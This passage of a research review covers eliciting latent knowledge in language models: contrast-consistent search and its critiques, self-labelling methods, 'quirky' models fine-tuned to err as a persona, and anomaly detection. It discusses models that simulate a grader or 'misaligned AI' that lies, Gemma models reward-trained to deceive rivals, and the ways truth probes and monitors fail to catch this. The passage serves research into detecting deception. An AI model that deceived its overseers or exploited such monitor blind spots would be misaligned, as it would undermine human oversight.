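| Mistral-7B | 96%, 97% | 0.89 | 100% | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 90%, 97% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.01 |

A search for directions that change an answer may find some that the model doesn't normally use. To rule this out, the researchers also removed each router from ordinary runs, without copying anything in. In OLMo-2, removing the belief router lowered accuracy on belief questions from 0.956 to 0.000, and removing the reality router lowered accuracy on reality questions from 1.000 to 0.022. The model mostly gave the other colour instead. Removing the wrong router or a random subspace changed accuracy by less than 0.01. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy also fell almost to zero, but it started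 lower, at 0.60 on belief questions and 0.77 on reality questions. The removals are better evidence than the swaps that the models rely on the routers, because the activations came from the model's own processing of the prompt.

One check was that copying a belief router into a question already about belief should leave the answer unchanged. It failed in the Qwen models, where the copying sometimes disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues attribute this to the donor sentences, which seem to produce activations slightly different from the model's usual ones at such a question. The check was uninformative in Mistral, because copying the router preserved the answer 66.7% of the time and copying a random subspace preserved it 63.3% of the time. The copied subspace may therefore contain more than an instruction to report a belief. The removal results don't have this problem because they don't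 depend on donor sentences.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B are also less reliable than those for the 14B version. The 7B model met the researchers' accuracy standard on only one of five samples of items, while the 14B model met it on all five.

### What a perfect probe missed

Steele and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the activations at the colour words to tell whether a colour came from a sentence about belief or one about reality. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe's accuracy was 1.000 at every layer from 1 to 28, and close to chance when they shuffled the labels. The high accuracy is unsurprising, because "Anna believes" comes before "blue" and attention can carry traces of those earlier words forward.

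The probe detects a distinction between belief and reality in the activations at the colour word. That distinction is absent from the subspace there that controls the colour in the answer, which works almost equally well for both. Someone who saw only the probe's result would probably miss this. The image models that count objects showed a similar gap, but here it lies between two sets of directions within a single token.

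The model may still use what the probe detects, since the router needs something to indicate which of the two colours is the believed one. The information at the colour word could serve as an address, as ordering IDs do in the restaurant stories. Steele and colleagues say that their router may be close to the pointer in a lookback, but that showing this would require changing the attention computation. Until someone does that, the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a probe can read a distinction perfectly at a word where the value that controls the answer doesn't carry that distinction.

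The same gap may help explain why Zhu and colleagues found that directions that predicted a character's belief well could still fail to change the model's answer. Because of this gap, a test for human simulation would have to examine both the words that state the facts and the point where the question is asked.

### Paintings, hypotheticals and the past

Beliefs are one of many contexts in which something can differ from reality. A blue cup can be green in a painting, or it might have been green if things were different. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested whether a model uses the same router for all these contexts. They trained a subspace on one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, to switch the answer to the alternative colour, then applied it unchanged to beliefs, paintings and statements about the past.

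The average transfer score was 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b, 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. The researchers had set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism, so two of the three models only just passed. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others. Transfer between belief and hypotheticals was no lower than between other kinds of context, so these models don't seem to handle belief differently.

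The models in this test have about three billion parameters. The same researchers had judged models of that size too unreliable for their study of belief, because the models couldn't consistently keep a belief apart from a contradicting fact. The results for belief are therefore weaker than those for the 7B and 14B models.

The shared router also has a simpler explanation. Each item contains one real colour and one alternative, so a signal meaning "the colour that isn't real" would work for beliefs, paintings and hypotheticals. Sentences with two layers of context are evidence against a single signal of this kind. In "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", a past belief contrasts with a present one, and neither has to match reality. In larger models trained to follow instructions, the past and present beliefs had separate routers, with no transfer between them, although the colour subspace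 carried over at 0.90 or more. The same pattern appeared for a painting of a photograph and for a painting inside a belief. Steele and colleagues leave open whether two simple alternatives, such as a belief and a painting, also have distinguishable routers.

Another of their experiments compared what a model reports with what it reasons with. The prompt gave the colour of a cup and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping one subspace always changed the colour the model reported but never the person it chose. Swapping another always changed the person, and changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. The separation was less complete in Falcon3, where swapping the first subspace also changed the person in 49% of cases. Pythia couldn't apply the rule.

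A model can therefore report one colour while applying the rule to another. It did so here only because the experimenters had altered its activations, and they tried only one rule. Still, researchers who find the value behind a model's report may not have found the value it reasons with.

### Facts that come from the prompt

Lookbacks retrieve information from earlier words. The model can fetch "coffee" or "red" because those words are in the prompt, and the belief router and reality router select between two colours that also appear there. All the texts follow short templates. Steele and colleagues describe the reality side of their mechanism as adjacent to the truth direction that Marks and Tegmark found, but they didn't compare the two.

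The shared format with a separate selector resembles one of the three ways a human simulator might arrange its activations. But a human simulator's prompt would usually state neither the truth nor the grader's belief, so a lookback may have no earlier word to retrieve. A model could still put both answers in a common format and select between them, but neither study tests whether it would.

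## Unsupervised searches for truth that found a character's opinion

The probes for Noor's beliefs were trained on labels, which the experimenters could supply because the stories describe what happened. Graders can't supply correct labels for the questions they get wrong. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels. They searched a model's activations for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values, since the negation of a true statement is false.

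### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two is true, and the method doesn't need labels showing which. The researchers run the model on both and record its activations at the last token of each.

The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one follows "Yes" and the other "No". To remove it, Burns and colleagues normalise the two groups separately. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and the average of all the "No" activations from each "No" version. A linear probe then converts the results into two probabilities: p⁺, that the "Yes" version is true, and p⁻, that the "No" version is true. Training adjusts the probe to lower this loss, averaged over all the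 questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second part, the confidence term, penalises it unless at least one probability is close to 0. For the question about cats, four possible outputs would give these losses:

| Probe's verdict | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
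|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably yes | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both versions true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| Probably no | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. That comes to 0.85 in the first row, which counts as yes, and 0.15 in the last, which counts as no. Both rows have the same loss, although yes is the correct answer because cats are mammals.

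The loss therefore doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways on the test questions and kept the better result. This requires some labels and means that accuracy can't fall below 50%. They also described a method that needs no labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and the side where the probe puts that statement is the false side. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

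Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a review is positive or choosing the right ending for a story. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the datasets. For the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%.

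They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most models' answers hardly changed, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may simply be due to the unusual prompt, and it doesn't show that the model represented the right answers while giving wrong ones.

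The logic built into the loss seems to contribute little. Burns and colleagues also applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data varies most, to the differences between the two activations in each pair. PCA reached 70.1% accuracy without requiring that probabilities add up to 1. The accuracy apparently comes mostly from the contrast pairs, whose two versions differ in little besides the last word and whether it is right.

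### Burns's case for listing the candidates

A direction that tracked what people believe would also be consistent and confident. Burns accepted this, and suspected that models of the time represented only something close to what a human would say is true. He expected more capable models to represent what is actually true as well, because doing so would help them predict text. Suppose a model reads a series of questions that no human can answer, each followed by the right answer. A good enough predictor should answer the next question correctly if it can, which requires it to represent that the earlier answers were right.

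Burns also expected a model to have few such truth-like features. Representing whether a statement is true, or whether a person would believe it, may often help the model, but representing whether Bill Gates would believe it would rarely help unless the prompt mentioned him. Researchers could therefore list the candidates by running CCS repeatedly, each time searching for a consistent direction uncorrelated with those already found. Burns imagined finding between two and eight, and thought that even about a thousand would be manageable.

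To identify the model's own judgment, Burns proposed using questions that the model can answer but humans can't. The feature for human belief should be close to 50/50 on these questions, while the feature for the model's own judgment should be confident. This would be harder if the model also represented what a misaligned AI would say. Researchers would then have two confident features, which would disagree on the questions where the misaligned AI would lie. Burns guessed that simulating a liar requires keeping track of its lies. If so, the disagreements should be easier to predict from the representations behind the liar's answers than from those behind the honest answers, and researchers could use this difference to tell the two features apart.

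One objection is that a simulated human can be just as confident and consistent as the model. In the vault, the grader who sees the diamond on the screen has no doubt that it is there. Burns replied that researchers can pick test questions on which people are known to have no opinion. That would identify the ordinary human viewpoint, which researchers could then discard in cases like the vault too. This method wouldn't rule out a simulated expert, or a crank, who is sure of the answer to everything.

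Another objection is that there may be an enormous number of consistent directions. Suppose a model stored 100 unrelated facts, each in its own dimension, with +1 for a statement and −1 for its negation. A direction could weight each dimension by +1 or −1, and every choice of weights would give opposite readings for a statement and its negation. There would be 2^100 equally consistent directions, and only one would answer every question correctly. Real models don't store facts this neatly, but the example shows that consistency under negation isn't enough to keep the number of candidate directions small, so Burns's plan depends on models representing few viewpoints.

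### Why any feature can satisfy the loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that the CCS loss has no special connection to truth. Their first theorem shows that for any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, some probe with the lowest possible loss gives the same answer as h to every question. The rule could be, for example, whether the question has an even number of letters.

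The proof takes a few lines. Let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then:

- consistency term: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0
- confidence term: h is 0 or 1, so either h or 1 − h is 0, and the smaller of the two squared is 0
- answer: ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h

The second theorem shows that any probe, even one that isn't perfectly confident, can be turned into one that gives any chosen set of answers with the same loss. The new probe replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the original probe's answer differs from the chosen one. For the cat question, this would turn 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8, and "yes" into "no". The consistency term stays at 0.01. The original confidence term would change, because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this bias by taking the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.1 both before and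 after the swap.

These theorems concern all possible functions from questions to answers. A linear probe can express only some of them, and training may not find all of those. But the loss alone is no reason to expect CCS to find truth, so what it finds in practice must depend on which features are prominent in the activations.

### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this mainly on Chinchilla-70B, a model trained only to predict text. They also used T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained each probe from 50 random starting points and compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, which sorts data into clusters.

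In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. All three methods did this well on unmodified prompts. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest, and the methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the last word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels could still classify the reviews, so the information about sentiment was present but less prominent.

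A probe can track whether a question ends in "Banana" or "Shed" and still be consistent. As in the first theorem, it gives a high probability to "positive" when the word is "Banana" and to "negative" when it is "Shed". A probe that detected only "Banana" would be inconsistent, because both versions of a question end in the same word. Chinchilla's activations evidently contain a direction for the combination of word and answer, and normalising, which subtracts the two averages, doesn't remove it.

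The result varied with the task and the model. When the task was to identify a text's topic, PCA and k-means still did well on Chinchilla despite the added words. On the film reviews, T5-11B behaved much like Chinchilla, but the instruction-tuned model was less affected by the added words.

The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, gave the review, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. It ended with the question "What do you think?" and one of the two possible answers. All three methods learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough in Chinchilla and T5-11B. In the instruction-tuned model, the researchers used five mentions to get a clear effect, and even then some CCS probes didn't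 predict her opinion.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that this result has a simpler explanation than the probe finding a belief attributed to Alice. In each pair, one version repeats the word Alice used and the other doesn't, so a probe that checked only whether the two words match would get the same score.

The third experiment avoided this problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The model saw three examples in which Alice chose the topic of a text from two options. She answered correctly unless the text was about a company. In that case she chose the other option, and the prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company". A fourth text followed without her answer. Half of these final texts were about companies.

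On the texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes in Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer. The probes did well on other topics, so they hadn't failed at the task in general. Probes that gave Alice's answer differed from those that gave the real topic only in their random starting point. PCA and k-means mostly gave the real topic, although texts about companies formed visibly separate clusters in the activations.

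Of the three experiments, this one is the most relevant to human simulation, because the probe had to apply Alice's habit to a new text, but it is also the least robust. In T5-11B, the probes mostly learned to distinguish companies from everything else, whether or not the prompt included Alice's habit. In the instruction-tuned model, they remained accurate on every topic.

The prompt's contrast pair was 'Alice says "Choice 1"' and 'Alice says "Choice 2"'. Given the worked examples, the true sentence about a company text is the one in which Alice gives the wrong topic. A probe that followed Alice may therefore have been detecting which sentence was true, or just which was more likely to come next. The experiment shows that CCS can return a character's answer when the experimenters wanted the correct one, but not that the model stores Alice's belief separately from its own judgment.

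The researchers also looked for beliefs that the prompt didn't describe. They wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, to test whether CCS would pick up the views of people who held that stance. The resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy.

Their last test of prompts used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, which makes it fairly close to a disagreement set for a poorly informed grader. The unsupervised methods did badly on Chinchilla with a plain prompt. They improved when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally and avoid popular myths, even when the instruction wasn't attributed to a "Professor Smith". Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions. The instruction may also have changed whose point of view the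 model was taking, which would fit the way Gemma's truth readings swung during role-play.

### Would better consistency tests help?

Farquhar and colleagues predict that future unsupervised methods will still have difficulty distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a simulated character. Researchers could add requirements, for instance that anything implied by a true statement must also be true. That would probably exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but a character's beliefs can meet the same requirements, and powerful models will be able to simulate many characters. Farquhar and colleagues also reject Burns's expectation that there will be few candidates, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing many sets of beliefs, such as those of political groups, cultures and famous people.

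A defender of Burns's position could reply that a more capable model should be more consistent in its own beliefs than in those of the people it simulates. Keeping a false picture of the world consistent takes effort, and a model benefits less from that effort when simulating a character than when making its own predictions. This may hold for elaborate falsehoods, but it is less convincing for the vault, where the grader believes that the camera works and the diamond is there, and those beliefs don't contradict each other.

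One could also object that Chinchilla was the wrong model to test. It was trained only to predict what people write, so it might contain only simulated writers and no judgment of its own. On this view, searching for the model's knowledge makes sense only after further training has given it a stable assistant persona.

But predicting human text also rewards a model for representing how things are. If a story says that a father has eaten all the cookies and his children go to the kitchen to get some, the next sentence depends on whether any cookies are left, not on what the children expect. Keeping one picture of reality and recording how each character's beliefs differ from it would be simpler than building a separate picture for each character. This argument is about efficiency, and the experiments with Alice don't test it.

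Farquhar and colleagues called for settings designed to test these methods. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) provides one. It applies unsupervised and supervised probes to models trained to make one persona's mistakes.

### From probes to self-generated labels

Later work tried to repair or replace CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes dealing with prominent distractions by grouping the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. If the clusters correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", this removes the difference between them before the search for truth begins. A grader's beliefs would be harder to remove this way, because they agree with the truth on most questions and may not form clusters of their own.

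Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a model's outputs instead of its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a set of examples and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. It searches for the labels with the highest score:

score = α · Σ log P(label | example, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

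P is the probability the model gives one label after seeing all the others, and α sets the balance between the two parts. For three labels, the sum is about −0.32 if the model can predict each with probability 0.9, and about −2.08 if it can only guess, at 0.5 each. Labels that follow a single pattern the model recognises therefore score higher. Calling every answer true would also be a predictable pattern, so the score subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same question as correct.

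Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, but less often as the search goes on.

With Llama 3 models, this method did as well as training on the correct labels, both on TruthfulQA and at judging solutions to school maths problems. It did better than training on crowdworkers' labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies. Wen and colleagues found the results suspiciously good, so they repeated the search on files with the labels removed, and one of the researchers reproduced the findings with separate code on another model.

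They also chose the task of guessing which of two blog posts was written by a man, at which models are much better than people. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time, while the model trained on its own labels was right 80% of the time, the same as when it was trained on correct labels. On this task, at least, the most coherent set of labels wasn't the one people would have given. The evidence from TruthfulQA is weaker, because a well-informed person knows the answers, so a model that simulated such a person would score as well as one that reported its own judgment.

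Wen and colleagues then trained an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The reward model, which scores replies during training, learned from labels produced by ICM instead of people. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model, and ICM did no better than guessing. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of an earlier version of the work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues add that ICM doesn't work with long inputs, because many examples have to fit into one prompt, and that people must still describe the task, because ICM gives them limited control over how the model behaves.

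*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, and treats the most coherent behaviours as those the pretrained model can describe most briefly. This helps explain why self-generated labels can be accurate. It also suggests how they could fail, since a common misconception may be just as easy to describe as the correct view.

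### The same failure in more realistic tests

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) checked whether these problems persist in newer models and more natural data. Using Llama 3.1, it tested CCS, PCA and a less compute-intensive relative of ICM, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples based on its previous labels. It didn't test methods that fine-tune the model, as full ICM does.

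In one test, the methods had to identify the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem, while a character in the prompt agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This reduced accuracy, whereas changing the tense of a solution made almost no difference. In another test, the statements were real political claims, and a claim's truth was unrelated to which side it favoured. Even with a prompt about factual accuracy, most methods sorted the claims by political leaning. Nobody had inserted an opinion into the text in this test, so it is better evidence than "Banana" and "Shed" that the problem would arise in practice.

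Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but many were at least as confident about the politics. The relabelling method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. This is a problem for Burns's plan to recognise human belief by its uncertainty, because a method's confidence may not reflect whether the question has an answer the model could know.

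They also tried something close to the rest of his plan. They collected many candidate directions, scored each on an easy task with known answers, and gave the best ones more weight when combining them. The easy task was to judge statements about which of two numbers is larger. Combining candidates sometimes helped, as when one combination of PCA directions avoided the political leaning of the claims. But it failed on comments from news sites, where the methods had to detect one kind of incivility and ignore another. Number comparisons would also be a poor choice for separating truth from a grader's belief, because graders get them right and the two therefore match.

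## Models trained to make one persona's mistakes

Chinchilla learned Alice's habits from a few lines of its prompt, so it had little need to store her answers separately from the right ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues instead fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and to make one systematic error when the name is "Bob". They call these quirky models. Since the researchers chose the error, they know both the truth and Bob's answer for every question, and can test which of the two a probe's output matches.

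They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, which gives 96 quirky models. Five of the datasets are about arithmetic. The others cover capital cities, the hemispheres and populations of cities, the authors of books, science questions, the sentiment of reviews, and whether one sentence follows from another. Every question has two possible answers, such as true and false. In arithmetic, Bob's error is to make the first digit of the result one too high:

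| Statement | Alice's answer | Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 23 + 45 = 68 | True | False |
| 23 + 45 = 78 | False | True |
| 23 + 45 = 69 | False | False |
| 12 × 12 = 144 | True | False |
| 12 × 12 = 244 | False | True |

Outside arithmetic, Bob relies on a faulty rule of thumb that gives the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

Some of the prompts ask outright what Bob thinks. For these, "True" is an accurate answer to the question about 12 × 12 = 244, because Bob thinks the equation is true. A quirky model in Bob's contexts is therefore between a model that states falsehoods and one that correctly reports another agent's false belief, like the models that read about Noor's pitcher, so Bob's answers aren't clear examples of a model contradicting its own judgment. This matters little for the probes, whose target is whether the statement itself is true.

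### From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones

The main test imitates a developer who can check a model's answers only on easy questions, in situations where the model is known to be truthful. The researchers train a probe on Alice's easy questions and test it on Bob's hard ones (in arithmetic, sums with longer numbers). The probe therefore has to work both for a persona for whom the model gives wrong answers and on questions the developer could not check.

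A probe trained on prompts that name Alice could easily have learned to track the model's output instead of the correct answer, because the two are the same in those prompts. They differ only when the prompt names Bob. On the disagreement set, a probe that still tracks the correct answer scores an AUROC of 1, and one that tracks Bob's answer scores 0.

Mallen and colleagues first tested whether probes could recover the truth in Bob's contexts. Probes trained with correct labels on those contexts scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 for probes in Alice's contexts, so training a model to give Bob's answers had hardly made the truth harder to recover. But a developer wouldn't have correct labels for Bob's contexts, so it matters more whether a probe trained on Alice's contexts finds the same information in Bob's.

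To measure this, they calculated the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three quantities are AUROCs for telling true answers from false ones. The floor is the score of the model's own output in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is the score in Alice's contexts, where the model is truthful. A probe that merely repeated the output would recover 0% of the gap, and one that did as well for Bob as is possible for Alice would recover 100%. On average, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the best probe scored 0.79:

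(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.26 / 0.34 ≈ 0.76

Mallen and colleagues report 75%, and the difference comes from rounding. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap when the persona changed but the questions didn't get harder. Harder questions therefore reduced the probe's recovery slightly more than the switch from Alice to Bob did.

The floor of 0.53 is an average over tasks on which the outputs behave very differently, so it does not mean the outputs are close to guessing on every task. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) shows how large the differences are in a replication that fine-tuned two models of about three billion parameters on 11 of the tasks. One was Mamba, a recurrent network, which reads a text by updating a compressed state of fixed size instead of attending back to earlier tokens.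 The other was BTLM, a transformer trained on the same collection of text. The table shows some of Mamba's scores on hard questions. The last column is for a probe trained on Alice's easy questions with Marks and Tegmark's simplest method, the difference between two averages.

| Task | Model's output for Bob | Model's output for Alice | Probe, tested on Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
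| Subtraction | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Addition | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Hemispheres | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Squaring | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Capitals | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Average of all 11 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

On authors, the probe recovered 92% of the gap in accuracy between the model's output for Bob and its output for Alice, even though the output for Bob was a good guide to what is false. On squaring, the probe recovered none of the gap. On capitals there was no gap, because the output was as accurate for Bob as for Alice, and more accurate than the probe. Calculated from the averages, the share of the gap recovered was about 76% for Mamba and about 70% for BTLM, with the model's output for Alice as the ceiling in both cases.

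Mallen and colleagues' best method did less well here, averaging 0.76 in Mamba. For BTLM, Paulo and colleagues report 0.52 in their summary, but their scores for the separate tasks average 0.71, so 0.52 is probably a misprint. The ranking of probing methods seems to depend on the model, but the main result holds in both models: a probe trained on Alice mostly still recovers the truth when the model answers as Bob. The Mamba result also shows that a model can keep the two answers separate without attention, although the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues traced depend on it.

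### Choosing a layer

Mallen and colleagues found that the outputs of middle-layer probes usually match the truth in Bob's contexts, while those of later-layer probes sometimes match the model's output instead. This fits the layers' roles. The last layer's activations directly determine the next token, so they must encode Bob's answer. Earlier layers can hold facts the model uses to compute an answer, including facts the answer contradicts. For Bob's sums, computing the true result is a natural first step towards the wrong one.

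A developer has no labels for Bob's questions, so they can't test probes there to pick the best layer. On Alice's questions, a probe on a late layer that encodes the output is as accurate as one on a middle layer that encodes the truth, so accuracy doesn't show which to use. Mallen and colleagues used a rule called the earliest informative layer. They tested each layer's probe on the kind of questions it was trained on, and took the first layer whose score was close to the best. This tends to select a layer where the model has worked out the answer but has not yet turned it into an output.

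*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines the same ambiguity in a simpler game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Each prompt assigns new letters to the two values, for example L for 0 and K for 1, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter comes next.

For an ally, "the bit is 1" and "the prescribed answer is 1" are the same label. Training a probe on either is the same calculation and gives the same probe. For a rival the two labels are opposites, which leads to an exact relation between the scores:

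AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

If a probe trained on allies scores 0.1 on the truth when the user is a rival, it must score 0.9 on the answer prescribed by the game. Someone who saw only the 0.1 might conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth, when the probe may have been tracking the prescribed answer.

This happened almost completely in versions of Gemma-2-9B trained by reward to play the game, which gave every rival the false answer. At the last layer, the probe trained on allies scored 0.006 on the truth, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still readable. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from including rivals.

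The depth at which the probe reversed supports Mallen and colleagues' account. In every plotted model whose ally-trained probe ended up reversed, the probe had scored 1.000 at earlier layers. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.000 from layer 18 to layer 21 and 0.056 at the last layer, layer 32. The probes didn't reverse in two models that never learned the game properly and gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. At the last layer, those probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on the truth.

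Small changes to a prompt can also determine which of the two labels a probe tracks. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B, without any reward training, 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and trained a new last-layer probe on the allies for each. These probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals. A single probe, trained under one further wording and then kept fixed, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For the wording with the lowest score, both the new probe and the fixed one were perfectly accurate on allies, but on the same rival prompts the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one scored 0.986. Perfect accuracy in truthful contexts therefore doesn't show that a probe will track the truth elsewhere, which is a problem for any rule that selects layers or probes by that accuracy.

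The game's prompt states the bit, so a probe could score 1.000 by finding a copy of the bit instead of a judgment. Most of the quirky datasets don't have this weakness. Jayabahu also tested a version in which the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma, a probe trained on both allies and rivals then stayed at chance up to layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, so it can't have been reading a copied word. However, three attempts at reward training failed to produce a reliable deceiver on this version, and the models that Jayabahu instructed to deceive gave false answers to only some of the rivals.

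These results don't show that the models use the direction a truth probe finds. Adding the direction learned from both allies and rivals to the activations of a reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a Gemma model only instructed to deceive, the ally-trained direction changed the answers more than the direction that predicted the truth better. The amount added was the same whether the true bit was 0 or 1, so even a large effect might have been only a bias towards answering 1.

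### Probes without labels

Mallen and colleagues also tried CCS and other unsupervised probes on quirky models. Because these probes don't need labels, a developer could train them on Bob's contexts as well as Alice's, so they wouldn't have to generalize from one persona to the other. The probes did worse with this extra data than when trained on Alice's contexts alone.

Paulo and colleagues saw the same thing. On Bob's hard questions, CCS averaged 0.71 in Mamba when trained on Alice's easy questions alone, and 0.54 when trained on all contexts. In BTLM it fell from 0.70 to 0.54. A method based on principal components, like the one Burns and colleagues compared with CCS, fell by only about 0.02 in each network.

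The simplest explanation is that restricting the data to Alice was a form of supervision. With only Alice's prompts, the truth and the model's output agree, and the name never varies. Adding Bob's prompts introduces a prominent difference that a probe can pick up instead, as it did with "Banana" and "Shed".

The scores for single tasks partly support this. On the sentiment of reviews, CCS in Mamba fell from 0.98 to 0.51. A probe that had switched to the model's output would have scored about 0.86, which is how well the output tracked the truth for Bob on this task. The probe had evidently found something unrelated to either the true answer or the model's output. The probes failed differently in the experiments with Alice's stated opinion, where they did find a character's view.

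### Detecting Bob without knowing the truth

A developer who can't recover the correct answer might still be able to detect that a model is producing its answer in an unusual way. This is called mechanistic anomaly detection. In the vault example, it would flag the answer "the diamond is safe" if the model produced it by a different process than usual, but it wouldn't determine where the diamond is.

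Mallen and colleagues' detector uses the truth probes from every layer. For each question, it collects their readings into a list x. It then learns the average list μ and the covariance Σ, which records how much the readings vary and how they vary together, from Alice's easy questions. A new question gets an anomaly score called the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

With a single layer, this score would be the number of standard deviations from the average. If the readings averaged 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading of 3.5 would score 3. With many layers, the score is also high for an unusual combination of readings, such as a middle layer that indicates "true" and a late one that indicates "false". The detector was trained without any examples of Bob, but it distinguished his hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

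In the replication, the averages were lower, between 0.76 and 0.82 in Mamba and between 0.81 and 0.85 in BTLM, depending on the probing method. The replication also leaves it unclear what the detector detects. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, most versions of the detector separated Alice from Bob almost perfectly in BTLM. But the model's output on that task was about as accurate for Bob (0.82) as for Alice (0.80), so wrong answers can't explain the detector's success there. The detector may have picked up the model's use of Bob's rule, even though that rule mostly gave right answers, or it may have picked up the name.

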